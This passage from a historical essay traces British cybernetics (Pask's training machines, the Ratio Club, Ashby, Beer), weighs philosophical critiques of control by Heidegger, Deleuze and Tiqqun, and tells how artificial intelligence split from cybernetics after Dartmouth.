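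In the plainest version of the task, the adaptive group learned no faster. The method helped when the buttons kept changing direction according to a rule, so that people had to remember what each button did while they tracked the needle. Nobody learned the task in two weeks with the most complicated rule and no lights to remind them, so Pask and Scott had to make the vehicle easier to control. They thought people who started with gentle pushes had time to build patterns of button presses before a big push could disrupt those patterns. That sounds right, though each condition had only four people.

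| Machine | Who paid | What the machine adjusted | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musicolour | Theatres, nightclubs and a ballroom | Thresholds and patterns of light | Nothing fixed in advance |
| SAKI | Companies that used punched cards | Time and prompting for each key | A set speed and accuracy |
| Tracking trainer | US Air Force | Strength of the pushes | A set score at full difficulty |

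Other researchers also worked on both office and weapons applications. In *Automated Feedback Trainers for Perceptual-Motor Skills*, Gaines (1967) reported similar work at Cambridge under a British Ministry of Defence contract. In a survey of earlier work, Gaines listed Pask's card-punch trainer alongside a machine for selecting and training operators of vehicles that are hard to control.

The Air Force also paid for a more ambitious paper on cybernetics and education. In it, Pask (1967) defined teaching as "the control of learning" and argued that people look for novelty and then try to make sense of it by learning to control it. Some students had done this to his machines by working out how the machines chose problems and making deliberate mistakes to change the problems. Pask noted that this was against the rules, but his theory predicted it, so he concluded that the machines needed improving.

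In a paper that an air force paid for, Pask proposed one of his most generous designs, which would let students suggest what to practise and how. The more their earlier suggestions had helped them learn, the more control they would get over the next step. A novice would have none and a half-trained student might have a good deal, but a fully trained student would lose it, having nothing left to learn. Pask thought this was practically identical to a conversation. It was closer to one than SAKI was, but the instructor's goal stayed fixed, while in a conversation either person can change the subject.

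### The men in the basement

The Ratio Club hardly needed a patron. John Bates, a neurologist, founded it in 1949 for people who had had "Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared", and suggested charging five shillings a meeting, with drinks extra. Members usually met in a basement below the nurses' quarters at the National Hospital in London, where they ate, drank beer and argued. Bates excluded professors so that members wouldn't feel obliged to defer to them.

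Husbands and Holland's *The Ratio Club* gives short biographies of all 21 members of the club. In the club's early years, ten members worked at universities, eight at hospitals or neurological institutes, and only three in defence or intelligence. Albert Uttley and Philip Woodward were at the Telecommunications Research Establishment, the military radar laboratory at Malvern, and the statistician I. J. Good worked for British intelligence.

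By contrast, thirteen of the 21 members had done military work during the war. Nine had worked on radar, two had studied how gunners follow a target with their eyes, and Good and Turing had broken codes.

Some biologists who had learned electronics for the war began to see a radar set as a kind of artificial sense organ, and to ask how an eye or an ear extracts information from a signal. The physicist Donald MacKay said that designing artificial sense organs for naval gun-directors had started him on the "slippery slope into brain research". Grey Walter traced his wheeled robots to wartime conversations with Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist who studied how people operate artillery machinery. Craik argued in 1943 that the mind builds small-scale models of reality to anticipate events, so he fits awkwardly into the tradition Pickering describes. He died in a traffic accident on the last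 day of the war in Europe, and Bates's notes for the club's first meeting include "No Craik", underlined three times.

War work may also have given them a taste for informality. John Pringle, a zoologist, ran all airborne radar development in Britain for a time when he was barely thirty. At Malvern, the engineer Alec Reeves believed that dead scientists were helping him with his war work. He gave Woodward a top-secret file of squiggles from a cathode ray tube and asked him to decide whether Michael Faraday had sent them. Pickering connects the imaginative freedom of British cybernetics with its lack of institutions, but people at this military laboratory also seem to have been free to pursue some very odd ideas.

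Some links continued in peacetime. Bates, a hospital neurologist, gave a talk on cybernetics to the Admiralty's radar establishment. The Wellcome Collection catalogue of his papers lists letters about the talk from 1948–49, as well as documents from a Ministry of Supply sub-committee on manual control.

### Ashby's move to Illinois

Ashby did not work on radar, and according to the University of Illinois Archives, he developed his ideas in his spare time. The war-surplus parts in the homeostat are weak evidence of military influence, because he had planned such a machine before the war and the parts show only what a hospital psychiatrist could get in 1948.

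His position changed in 1961, when he joined von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois. The US Navy and Air Force research offices funded the laboratory, as they did McCulloch's group. This was the money Andrew described as free of military requirements. He adds that a change in that policy was one of the reasons von Foerster gave for closing the laboratory.

Ashby's writing offers a rough check on Andrew's claim. His 1956 book, published while he was working at a mental hospital, contains the general facing ten enemy divisions, the exercise on anti-aircraft fire and the remarks about Hitler. His 1970 paper with Conant, written after he had moved to Illinois, has a cow in a cold wind. If American military money had pulled his thinking towards war, one might expect the military examples to be in the later work. Two works are a small sample, and examples are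 only part of a theory, but Ashby had formulated the law of requisite variety before he went to Illinois.

### Beer's route to the steelworks

Operational research, Beer's first profession, developed in wartime Britain alongside radar. Scientists used fairly simple mathematics to get better results from existing weapons, for example by calculating how aircraft should search for U-boats. Beer had no part in this work. According to *Stafford Beer*, he joined the Royal Artillery as a gunner in 1944, commanded a company of Gurkhas in India and became a staff captain in intelligence in the Punjab. He returned to Britain in 1947 and stayed in the army as a psychologist. He had tried to use symbolic logic to organise large numbers of men in the army, but he first heard of operational research as a field when he came home.

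In 1949 Beer went to Samuel Fox, a steel firm in the United Steel group, and set up an operational research section. Pickering thinks it was probably the first in Britain outside the armed forces. But *Jonathan Rosenhead*, The Santiago Boys' interview with a former colleague of Beer's, describes another steel industry group under Charles Goodeve, who had done scientific work for the Navy and was helping to found a club for operational researchers by 1948.

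The method was not tied to any particular politics. In *David Edgerton*, from The Santiago Boys, the historian points out that the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, who was close to the Communist Party, hoped operational research would make a socialist economy possible. Edgerton also says that wartime operations rooms copied the control rooms of power stations, so the military precedent for Beer's System Four room had a civilian precedent of its own.

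The steel industry influenced Beer's ideas more clearly than the army did. The productivity ratios in the viable system model grew out of measures he devised at Samuel Fox in the early 1950s to forecast how long a job would take. Both the managers and their customers wanted these forecasts. In 1961 Beer founded a consulting firm, SIGMA, where staff stood and applauded when a new contract came in. Rosenhead's first job there was for a military client, the NAAFI, which ran canteens and shops for the armed forces, but he was working out rules for how much stock to hold.

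### Did the money shape the ideas?

A sponsor's name on a report does not show that the sponsor influenced its contents. Much better evidence would include a letter asking for a particular result, a design that changed when the customer changed, or an idea traced to a problem the sponsor had set.

The reports that Pask wrote for the Air Force contain no such request, though his correspondence with its European office might. The difference between Musicolour and SAKI is evidence of the second kind. When Pask began selling to employers, his machines acquired a target that the person using them had not chosen, and the tracking trainer had one too. But the adaptive principle was not the Air Force's idea, since Pask had built Musicolour eleven years before the earliest Air Force report that he and Scott cite. Patronage did shape the machines by affecting who set the goal, which is the point that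 matters most to the argument about domination. The clearest case involves companies that punched cards, so a history that considers only military patrons would miss it.

Andrew's view that the money came without conditions fits Ashby fairly well. It is less convincing for Pask, whom Andrew does not discuss. Pask worked on tracking, a task that gunners and pilots perform, and he could have chosen the topic to please his sponsor and win another contract without being told to. Funding without conditions can also run out, as von Foerster's did.

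MacKay and Walter themselves said that wartime training influenced the Ratio Club, which is good evidence that it did. Wartime training explains much less about the four main British cyberneticians in Pickering's book. Only Walter had worked on radar. Pask was at school for most of the war, Beer was a young soldier, and Ashby was a psychiatrist with a theory of his own. Pickering is therefore right that these men did not get their ideas from military research, but he chose them from a movement in which many others did.

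Sponsors may have had their largest effect through what they did not fund. Research on keeping a needle in the middle of a dial had a sponsor for years. Pask was free to build light shows, but the nightclubs could not support Musicolour, and Beer never got the endowment he wanted for his pond.

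## Philosophers who saw cybernetics as total government

While Beer was looking for funding for his pond, the German philosopher Martin Heidegger was telling audiences that cybernetics would soon direct all the sciences. French writers later made related criticisms, treating cybernetics as a way of governing whole populations. They cared little about who had paid for it. Some of them objected to steering by feedback in any form, and defenders of the adaptive reading will find that objection much harder to answer than complaints about command.

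### Heidegger and the new universal science

Heidegger wrote "The End of Philosophy and the Task of Thinking" for a UNESCO conference in 1964. He argued that philosophy had broken up into psychology, sociology, logic and other separate sciences, and that cybernetics would reunite them by describing whatever they studied as a process steered by information. By the "end" of philosophy he meant its completion more than its collapse. He expected cybernetics to guide the planning of human labour, turn the arts into "regulated-regulating instruments of information" and reduce language to an exchange of *Nachrichten*. The standard English translation of that word is "news", but the French translation printed alongside it in Hyperlogos' *GA14* has "messages", which fits the argument better.

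In September 1966 the magazine *Der Spiegel* interviewed Heidegger, largely about his conduct under the Nazis. Asked what had taken the place of philosophy, he replied, "Cybernetics." At his request, the magazine published the interview only after he died in 1976.

Heidegger's main source on cybernetics was Wiener. Sanguineti (2026), in *Heidegger ante la era de la cibernética (inteligencia artificial)*, collects Heidegger's remarks on cybernetics and finds him quoting a German translation of *The Human Use of Human Beings* as early as 1962. In one quotation, Wiener says that to see the whole world and give it orders is almost the same as being everywhere. In another, he says that to live effectively is to live with adequate information. Heidegger treated these as a single outlook, although the first is about command and the second about adaptation. The remark about giving orders is also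 less sinister in context, because Wiener was explaining how an architect in Europe could supervise a building in America by sending messages instead of travelling.

Heidegger's deeper objection was to Wiener's view that people share language, to some degree, with the machines they build. Torres Gregory explains in *Heidegger On Traditional Language And Technological Language* that Heidegger thought this could be true only if language were nothing more than sending signals. He believed that language lets things appear to us in the first place.

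Heidegger gave his fullest account in a 1965 lecture, translated as *On the Question Concerning the Determination of the Matter for Thinking*, where he said that cybernetics, for the time being, regards the human being as "a disturbing factor" in its calculations. He returned to the subject in Athens in April 1967. Polt (2015), in *A Heideggerian Critique of Cyberbeing*, quotes him as saying that for cybernetics "the basic feature of all calculable world processes is steering". On this view, living things and automatic machines differ only in detail, and people and their world form one closed loop. His example was genetics, where biologists had begun to speak of a program stored in the genes.

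The phrase about disturbance fits Beer's steel firm quite well, since the managers there see a worker who stays at home as a dip in a ratio, but it fits the unlocked homeostat less well because no unit in it is merely a source of trouble for the rest.

### Orders that nobody gives

These remarks draw on Heidegger's idea of *Gestell*, or enframing, a way of seeing in which everything appears as stock that people can order, store, use up and replace. His example in *The Question Concerning Technology* is a forester who walks the same path as his grandfather did. The grandson works for the timber industry, which supplies cellulose for paper. The paper goes to newspapers, which shape what the public thinks. Heidegger's example treats the forester and the readers as stock, along with the trees.

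Vaughan (1995), in *Heidegger's Late Address on Art*, stresses that enframing has no will behind it and that the people who use the stock are part of it too. Heidegger thought that people only seem to command technology and really serve it.

This view is bleaker than Wiener's and in one way less useful. Wiener feared that a powerful few would use the new machines against everybody else. Sanguineti notes that Heidegger never mentions this fear, because he was judging how things appear to people and had little interest in who gains. But somebody owns the paper mill, and the concept of "enframing" doesn't help a reader work out whether a forester could refuse an order or get a better wage.

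Heidegger came closest to that kind of question in a 1966–67 seminar on Heraclitus with the philosopher Eugen Fink. They were discussing a fragment in which lightning steers all things. Fink observed that the gods of Greek myth steer without violence, while human steering always involves some, and he worried that genetics would one day let pharmacists rule the world. Heidegger asked whether steering without violence was possible. He left the question open, but the adaptive reading depends on such steering being possible.

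Sanguineti thinks a reader could replace "cybernetics" with "artificial intelligence" throughout the 1965 lecture without changing its sense. Thomson (2025), in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, likewise applies Heidegger's thinking about nuclear technology to newer machines. The substitution works because Heidegger defines cybernetics so broadly that "statistics" or "management" would also fit most of the sentences.

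His forecast is hard to judge for a similar reason. Universities closed their cybernetics departments, which looks like a failure, but Hui (2024), in *Cybernetics for the 21st Century*, suggests that cybernetics may have vanished from view only because it is everywhere, like air. That may be true of words such as "feedback" and "information", but it is a poor defence of Heidegger because both the presence and the absence of cybernetics would then count in his favour.

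### When useful replaces true

Part of Heidegger's case does apply to the British work, though that part has nothing to do with command. He complained that in modern research "scientific truth is equated with the efficiency of these effects", meaning the effects of applying a theory. Ashby's card that reads "'Knowing' means controlling" is an almost perfect example, as is Beer's remark that people do not want an answer but want to use it. Pickering admires the British cyberneticians for putting doing before knowing, which Heidegger saw as a symptom of the problem.

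The French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard applied the complaint to institutions. In *The Postmodern Condition* (1979), a report for the universities council of Quebec, he used "performativity" to mean getting the most output for the least input. He argued that when knowledge is judged this way, people ask whether research is useful and no longer ask whether it is true.

Lyotard's term is easily confused with Pickering's "performative", which covers anything that things do, useful or not. A leech in a tank performs in Pickering's sense whatever it does, but it would have met Lyotard's standard only if it had helped to sell steel. Beer wanted his pond to perform in both senses, but he never got the money for his research, so the pond could illustrate Lyotard's complaint as well as Pickering's thesis.

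### From moulds to modulation

Gilles Deleuze published *Postscript on the Societies of Control*, a short essay that names no cybernetician, in a French magazine in 1990. It starts from the work of the historian and philosopher Michel Foucault, who had described how nineteenth-century institutions shaped people by shutting them in. A person passed from school to barracks to factory, each with its own walls, timetable and rules.

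Deleuze thought these institutions were declining and that control, a term he took from Burroughs, was replacing them. He compared the old institutions to moulds, which give things a fixed shape, and described control as a modulation, like "a self-deforming cast" that changes from moment to moment. In the old system people kept starting again, but under control "one is never finished with anything". Merit pay replaces the fixed wage, continuous training replaces school, and continuous assessment replaces the examination.

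A warehouse shows the difference. Suppose each packer must pack 100 parcels an hour. This is a mould, and a packer who has reached 100 can slow down. Now suppose that every Monday the managers set the quota at the previous week's average and pay a bonus to anyone who beats it. In the first week all the packers speed up by 4 per cent, so the quota rises to 104. If they do the same every week, the quota reaches about 122 after five weeks, although nobody has ordered them to work faster.

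Musicolour's thresholds followed the same rule, so a performer had to keep doing something new. SAKI resembles Deleuze's continuous training even more closely, since it tested the trainee on every key as it taught her. Deleuze's argument is therefore relevant to British cybernetics, though he did not discuss it. But the clarinettist was playing for an audience and could put down her instrument, and SAKI's trainee was finished once she reached the set speed. Packers who need the job can't walk away, and they never reach a point where they are finished.

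Deleuze also saw how modulation divides people. Factory workers faced one boss and one wage, so a union could organise them all. Merit pay makes workers compete with each other. In the warehouse, the packers could hold the quota at 100 by agreeing to ignore the bonus, but each would be tempted to break the agreement. Deleuze asked whether unions could adapt but did not answer.

Deleuze's other main example came from his friend Félix Guattari, who imagined a city where residents open barriers with an electronic card. The card might not work on some days or at some hours. Deleuze added that "what counts is not the barrier but the computer" that tracks where everyone is. In an earlier text, quoted in *Periodizing With Control*, he compared control to a motorway system, where people drive "freely" and without confinement but are still perfectly controlled.

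Deleuze thought that freedom and domination were in conflict both under control and under the system before it, and he did not claim that control was worse. People had "only to look for new weapons". His claim that confinement was ending has not held up well, because prisons, hospitals and schools still exist. He did allow that older methods might return in altered form, and in practice electronic tags have been used alongside prison cells.

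### The machine for governing

Tiqqun, an anonymous French collective, explicitly described cybernetics as total government. Its *The Cybernetic Hypothesis* (2001) opens with a sentence by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar who reviewed Wiener's *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in December 1948. Dubarle imagined a governing machine that might one day make up for politicians' shortcomings.

Tiqqun thought that roughly this had happened, though without any single machine. Liberals had supposed that people follow their own interests and that the market reconciles those interests. The cybernetic hypothesis, as Tiqqun called it, held instead that people's behaviour can be programmed and that the need to keep a system alive steers everyone in it. The collective took this partly from Wiener and partly from Karl Deutsch, an American political scientist whose book *The Nerves of Government* (1963) described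 governing as the handling of information and decisions.

Wiener had already answered Dubarle in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He was less afraid of governing machines themselves than of people using them to control the rest of humanity. He also feared that leaders might govern by methods as indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had devised them. The founder of cybernetics was therefore suspicious of it before Tiqqun was, but unlike Tiqqun, he thought people could use it well.

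The idea of a technique of government owes much to Foucault. In his 1978 lectures, he discussed an old comparison between government and running a ship, which involves looking after the sailors, the vessel and the cargo, and reckoning with winds and rocks. He later described government as guiding the conduct of others by arranging what they are able to do. Government in this sense requires people who can act in more than one way. Foucault's description fits Wiener's helmsman better than any account based on orders.

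Nemenyi recounts that at a 1975 conference in New York, Foucault also described a cruder case, the interrogations in the prisons of Brazil's military dictatorship. A torturer received questions on a computer terminal, tortured the prisoner until he answered, and typed in the reply. The computer compared the reply with the information it already held, and the torture went on until the answers were consistent, whether or not they were true. The arrangement relied on feedback, and it kept whoever was asking the questions out of sight.

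Tiqqun's definition doesn't require guns, prisons or orders from the centre, so it comes closer to Ashby and Beer than Heidegger's does. Ashby defined survival as keeping essential variables within limits. Beer designed organisations to stay viable, and let the corporation overrule a division that threatened the whole. Anyone who objects to steering people for the sake of a system's survival is therefore objecting to the central aim of Beer's viable system model. This objection applies less to Ashby, because most of his systems were animals, and nobody imposes on an animal the need to keep its blood pressure up.

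### Why adaptation is no defence

Hanlon accused Beer of increasing the power at the top. Beer's defenders could reply that his design relied on autonomy and mutual veto. Pickering gives the same kind of reply to critics of cybernetics in general. In his chapter of Hui's collection, he writes that "control in British cybernetics meant conversation" and suggests that people who dislike authoritarian control should take an interest in it.

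Showing that British cybernetics was adaptive doesn't answer Deleuze and Tiqqun. They agree that the new kind of control adapts, gives people room to act and responds to feedback, and they object to it for those reasons, so more evidence of adaptiveness strengthens their case. In Beer's steel firm, for example, a division could hire and buy as it liked while a computer monitored its productivity ratio. Pickering would point to the division's freedom, but Deleuze would point to the monitoring that came with it.

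The two sides sometimes use similar examples, as they do with psychiatry. Pickering praises Kingsley Hall in London, where R. D. Laing and his colleagues lived with their patients in the 1960s and expected to be changed by them. Deleuze cites community psychiatry, day hospitals and home care as reforms that at first offered new freedom but later contributed to control as strict as any confinement. Both could be right, because the doctors at Kingsley Hall gave up much of their authority, whereas a clinic can let a patient live at home and keep the power to bring him back. To judge a particular clinic, a historian would need to know whether staff went to the homes of patients who missed appointments.

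Their objection is too broad. If command and adaptation are both domination, so is almost every way of dealing with people. A teacher who slows down for a struggling pupil is modulating, and so is a nurse who changes the dose when a patient is in pain. The objection can't help the packers without a way to distinguish the warehouse from these cases.

Deleuze's examples suggest that tracking is one way to distinguish control from adaptation. Guattari's city depends on a computer that tracks where everyone is, while a unit in the homeostat responds only when its own magnet swings too far. This difference is the best defence of the adaptive reading, but it applies much better to the homeostat than to Project Cybersyn, whose designers wanted daily figures from every factory.

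Nemenyi draws a related test from Wiener. Networks with conflicting purposes compete to learn about one another while hiding what they know, and the one that learns more about its opponent than it reveals about itself gains control. In the warehouse, the managers know every packer's hourly rate, but the packers may not know how the managers calculate the average. Publishing the formula would make it easier for the packers to organise, though it would not end the managers' power.

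People who want to stay silent may be the hardest case for Beer's approach. In a 1990 interview with the philosopher Toni Negri, Deleuze proposed creating gaps in communication, like circuit breakers, where people could escape control. Tiqqun similarly recommended fog, interference and slowness. Beer tried all his life to increase communication, with his television dials and automatic alarms. Von Foerster's demand that people be allowed to state their own purposes also fails to address those who would rather not state them.

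A right to silence has drawbacks too. A manager who hides a workshop's bad figures may be protecting its workers or hiding a gas leak. Beer built his alarms with the second kind of manager in mind. Tiqqun wrote little about such dangers, and a society that took its advice would still need a way to learn about them. A sensible compromise would let people withhold information about themselves more easily than information about dangers to others, although the two often overlap.

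### Replies from history and philosophy

The historian Rindzevičiūtė (2021), in *The Cybernetic Prediction*, replies that critics have often mistaken cybernetics for a belief that everything is determined. She shows that Wiener saw the world as changing and uncertain, so a prediction was only a guess for the controller to correct as new information arrived. She is right about Wiener, and her correction is fair. But it doesn't answer Deleuze, because an insurance company also works with guesses and probabilities, and can raise a driver's premium without knowing whether he will crash.

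Pickering more boldly uses Heidegger to support his own case, applying the term "enframing" to the command-and-control engineering he opposes and presenting British cybernetics as an alternative. In his chapter for Hui, he adds a Chinese example from the historian Joseph Needham, who distinguished Confucian engineers, who held rivers back with dykes, from Daoist ones, who worked with the flow. The ancient Dujiangyan dam on the Min River fits the Daoist approach because it acts differently depending on how much water is passing. Pickering also admits that enframing and cybernetic projects often use the same hardware, and says the difference is in how people arrange it.

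But Heidegger's enframing covers more than command. Beer's pond would have been a striking example of it, since he wanted to use a living ecosystem as a component in managing a steel mill. Hui quotes a notebook from around 1940, before cybernetics had a name, in which Heidegger wrote that talk of the "organic" might turn out to be technology's triumph over "the domain of growth". On that view, managing the mill with a pond is no improvement on managing it with a computer. Pickering can use the term more narrowly, and his version is easier to apply to actual dams, but he can't claim Heidegger's support for his alternative.

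Hui takes this difficulty more seriously. His example, from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, is the Guimbal turbine, which sits inside a river. The current both drives and cools the turbine, so a faster current makes it produce more heat but also carries more heat away. Simondon admired the way the river and the machine worked together, whereas Heidegger had looked at a power station on the Rhine and seen a river reduced to stock. The turbine fits both views, because it works with the river in order to use it.

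Hui therefore doubts that the old division between active people and passive nature, which Pickering also rejects, is still the main danger. In his view, cybernetics has largely overcome that division, and the danger may now be a kind of thinking that absorbs everything into one system. He reads Deleuze's control societies as societies governed through automatic systems that regulate themselves, on the scale of a company, a city or the planet. He often speaks of recursion instead of feedback. A recursive process returns to itself, is changed each time, and can use accidents as well as correct them.

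Hui wants to keep this way of thinking but develop many local versions of it, which he calls technodiversity. Farmers once fought insects with whatever their region offered, whereas a modern pesticide works the same way everywhere and can do different kinds of damage in different places. The example works well for ecology but leaves out a lot about politics, because a local system can oppress people as thoroughly as a global one. In his introduction, Hui himself counts China's one-child policy among the applications of cybernetics. He carefully separates locality from nationalism, but he doesn't explain who within a locality would decide which technology to adopt.

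Bernard Geoghegan's *Code* (2023) shows that the French critics of cybernetics were heirs to a body of theory that had already absorbed a good deal of it. After the war, ideas about information and codes travelled from American research into French anthropology, psychoanalysis and literary theory through people such as Claude Lévi-Strauss, Roman Jakobson and Jacques Lacan. Geoghegan also finds origins of cybernetics outside the war, in earlier hopes for government by experts and in colonial fieldwork, including Bateson and Mead's in Bali.

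Deleuze, for example, drew on cybernetics, though he named no cybernetician in the *Postscript*. His contrast between moulding and modulation comes from Simondon, whom Wiener had influenced. He and Guattari took the word "plateau" in the title of *A Thousand Plateaus* from Bateson. Nemenyi points out that Deleuze's sequence of machines closely parallels Wiener's division of modern history into the ages of the clock, the steam engine and communication.

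Deleuze's debts to Bateson and Wiener are at least a reason to stop treating him as an outsider who misunderstood the science. Some readers may trust him less because of these debts. But Pickering insists that the homeostat's connection to wartime radar doesn't discredit it, and if he is right, the same reasoning applies to the *Postscript* and its sources.

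## The split between cybernetics and artificial intelligence

When Heidegger told *Der Spiegel* in 1966 that cybernetics had replaced philosophy, American research money was already going to a younger field, artificial intelligence (AI). Admirers of Walter, Ashby and Pask sometimes describe cybernetics as an alternative that AI didn't pursue, and suggest that it would have led to machines that fit better into people's lives.

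### The summer at Dartmouth

John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, wanted ten scientists to spend the summer of 1956 working on thinking machines. He applied for funding with Shannon, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, and Marvin Minsky, who had built a machine that simulated learning in a network of nerve cells. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. In 1959 Beer took the opposite view for cybernetics, placing the brain among the systems that nobody could ever fully describe.

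The proposal still included the work of cyberneticians. One of its seven topics was networks of nerve cells, for which the four credited McCulloch, Pitts and Uttley, the radar scientist from the Ratio Club.

McCarthy later gave two reasons for the name "artificial intelligence". In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he recalls that Shannon had insisted on a modest title, *Automata Studies*, for a collection of papers they were editing. Many of the papers seemed pedestrian to McCarthy, so for the summer project he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast". In his *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence* (1988), he adds that he wanted to escape any association with cybernetics, whose emphasis on analogue feedback he thought misguided, and to avoid having to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

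Both accounts date from more than thirty years after the event, and the proposal doesn't mention cybernetics, so the rivalry may have looked sharper in hindsight. But "cybernetics" was an awkward label anyway. *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, a review of Kline's book in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that by the 1950s the word meant a field of study, a philosophy, a theory of automation and a fad.

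Ray Solomonoff, one of three people who stayed for all eight weeks of the Dartmouth workshop, left the best record of who came. His widow Grace used his notes in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*. The Rockefeller Foundation had given only half the money requested, and most people came for a few days. Wiener stayed away, but McCulloch came, as did Bigelow, who had worked with Wiener on the anti-aircraft predictor.

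Ashby also came, and on Monday 23 July he described the homeostat to an audience of four. They wrote down two weaknesses that he had already admitted in print: it forgot, and it searched slowly. Solomonoff also noted McCarthy's view that the only real problem was how to speed up the search for a solution, and added that Ashby "feels the same but has fewer ideas". The note shows that the two men agreed on the problem. Ashby wanted to begin slowly, as evolution had, with the machine selecting among possibilities supplied by a table of random numbers, whereas McCarthy wanted to write programs that would search more cleverly.

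Minsky moved from cybernetics to artificial intelligence that summer. He had been trying to make networks of nerve cells learn, until Solomonoff showed him a scheme for predicting sequences of symbols. Minsky later wrote that these ideas "completely replaced my older approach". Kline (2011), in *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, used unpublished archives to trace the complicated relations between the three fields in the 1950s. The fields shared people and problems, and the cybernetician Ashby contributed a paper to the book *Automata Studies*. Cybernetics and AI split as AI researchers decided that thinking meant following formal rules, which any suitable machine could do, and that they could leave the brain to the physiologists.

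### A tortoise and a theorem

Walter built his first two tortoises in Bristol in 1948 and 1949. Each had two sensors: a photocell that turned with the front wheel and a switch that closed when the shell hit something. Two valves amplified the signals, and two motors steered and drove the machine.

| What the tortoise met | Steering motor | Driving motor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Full speed | Half speed | Wandered in loops |
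| Moderate light | Off | Full speed | Headed for the light |
| Very bright light | Half speed | Full speed | Veered away |
| An obstacle | Alternated | Alternated | Pushed and turned until free |

A low battery made the amplifier less sensitive, so a bright lamp had the effect of a moderate one. Walter put a bright lamp in the tortoise's hutch, along with a charger. A tortoise with a full battery would turn away at the door, and one with a low battery was supposed to go in.

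Walter had fitted each tortoise with a small lamp that lit up whenever the steering motor was running. When a tortoise faced a mirror, its photocell picked up the lamp's reflection and stopped the steering, which put out the lamp. The steering then started again and relit it, so the tortoise flickered and jigged in front of the mirror. Nobody had planned this behaviour, and Walter remarked that people might take it as evidence of self-awareness if they saw it in an animal.

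Newell and Simon came to Dartmouth with the Logic Theorist, a program they had written with Cliff Shaw of RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. It proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. One of them states that if p implies not-p, then p is false. The program's proof begins with an axiom:

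(A or A) implies A

It puts "not-p" in place of A:

(not-p or not-p) implies not-p

In *Principia*, "p implies q" is shorthand for "not-p or q", so the expression in brackets can become "p implies not-p", and the theorem follows:

(p implies not-p) implies not-p

The program worked backwards from the theorem it was trying to prove. It looked for an axiom or an already proved theorem of similar form, and tried substitutions that would make the two match. If none did, it looked for an easier statement from which the theorem would follow and tried to prove that instead. Such rules of thumb are called heuristics, a word the Dartmouth group had to look up in the mathematics department's dictionary. The program proved 38 of the 52 theorems its designers gave it. One of its proofs was better than Whitehead and Russell's, though The Dartmouth's *AI conference returns to College after 50 yrs* (2006)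 mistakenly attributes the original proof to the program's designers.

Unlike the homeostat, the Logic Theorist could reuse its earlier solutions, but it worked only with formulas. A robot tortoise could get round a chair that somebody had just moved, though it could not report the chair's location.

Pickering admires the tortoise because it acts in the world without representing it. Its mirror dance is a good example of behaviour that emerges from a machine and its surroundings together. The dance is weaker evidence that the world is unknowable, because anyone with the circuit diagram can easily explain it.

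### Why the programs won the money

Both sides had military sponsors, but AI gained a much better one in the early 1960s. In McCarthy's account, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider told the Air Force that it was building large command and control systems without supporting the science they needed. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) then offered to create an office with a budget if Licklider would run it. McCarthy thought that AI would have grown far more slowly in America if its founders had needed to persuade committees of physicists and biologists. Licklider, who did the most to fund AI, had come to computers partly through cybernetics, as a guest at one of the Macy conferences.

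The digital computer also helped artificial intelligence. McCarthy says that Dartmouth was where people first publicly stressed programming computers over building machines, and that Wiener, McCulloch and Ashby had not thought in those terms. Turing had, in 1950, but when McCarthy asked a panel of AI pioneers years later, none had read the article early in their work. A student could copy a program, change one line and run it again the same afternoon, and next year's computer would run it faster. Changing hardware was slower, since anyone who wanted a better tortoise had to solder one, and Ashby spent years rewiring DAMS without coming to understand it.

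AI researchers also had results to show, though McCarthy recalled that only two teams at Dartmouth had any from actual programs: Newell, Simon and Shaw, and Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose program learned to play checkers. Ray Solomonoff thought most of the others chose hard problems in narrow fields to prove that their techniques were useful, which he called the "demo to sponsor" problem. He would have preferred to study easy problems of many kinds and find out what they had in common.

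The tortoises also made good demonstrations, and visitors to the 1951 Festival of Britain enjoyed them. But a sponsor could imagine that a better theorem-prover might lead to something useful, such as a program that planned supplies or checked designs, and it was much harder to think of a use for a better tortoise.

In 1969 Congress restricted military research funding to projects with a direct military use. This seems to be the change von Foerster blamed for the closure of his laboratory. It also hurt AI researchers, but they found it easier to name a military use for their work.

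### A road under another name

Researchers later took up much of what AI had dropped. Rodney Brooks read Walter's book as a boy in Australia and tried to build a tortoise of his own. At MIT in the 1980s he attacked the standard design for robots, in which a program built a model of the room, made a plan and carried it out. He preferred to layer simple behaviours, each connecting sensors to motors. One of his group's robots, Herbert, collected empty drinks cans from offices. Its hand closed when something came between its fingers, and its arm drew back once the hand had closed. The hand received no signal that the arm had found a can, so it would also take one that somebody handed to it.

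Brooks helped to found iRobot, which sold millions of Roomba vacuum cleaners. The early ones bumped around the furniture much as a tortoise would. The company also sold the US Army a bomb-disposal robot that a soldier steers by remote control, so it made both robots that found their own way and a robot that carried out orders.

Machine learning has an even closer connection to Wiener. The engineer Bernard Widrow, who apparently visited the Dartmouth workshop, published a learning rule with Marcian Hoff in 1960. A program multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with the right answer. It then corrects each weight:

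new weight = old weight + r × error × input

The number r sets how strongly the program corrects itself. Suppose the program has a single weight of 3, the input is 2 and the right answer is 10. The output is 6, so the error is 4. If r is 0.1, the weight rises to 3.8 and the output to 7.6. The next correction raises the output to 8.56, and the error keeps shrinking. If r is 0.6, the weight jumps to 7.8 and the output to 15.6. The next correction drops the output to 2.16, and the swings keep growing, which is the same overcorrection as in purpose tremor.

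If r is small, Widrow and Hoff's rule settles close to the weights that Wiener's equations give. It approaches them by correcting one error after another, without the statistics of the plane's path that Wiener needed to solve for them. Backpropagation, which became popular in 1986, extends this kind of correction to networks with many layers. Companies use it to train large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, as the predictor forecast a plane's position from its earlier ones.

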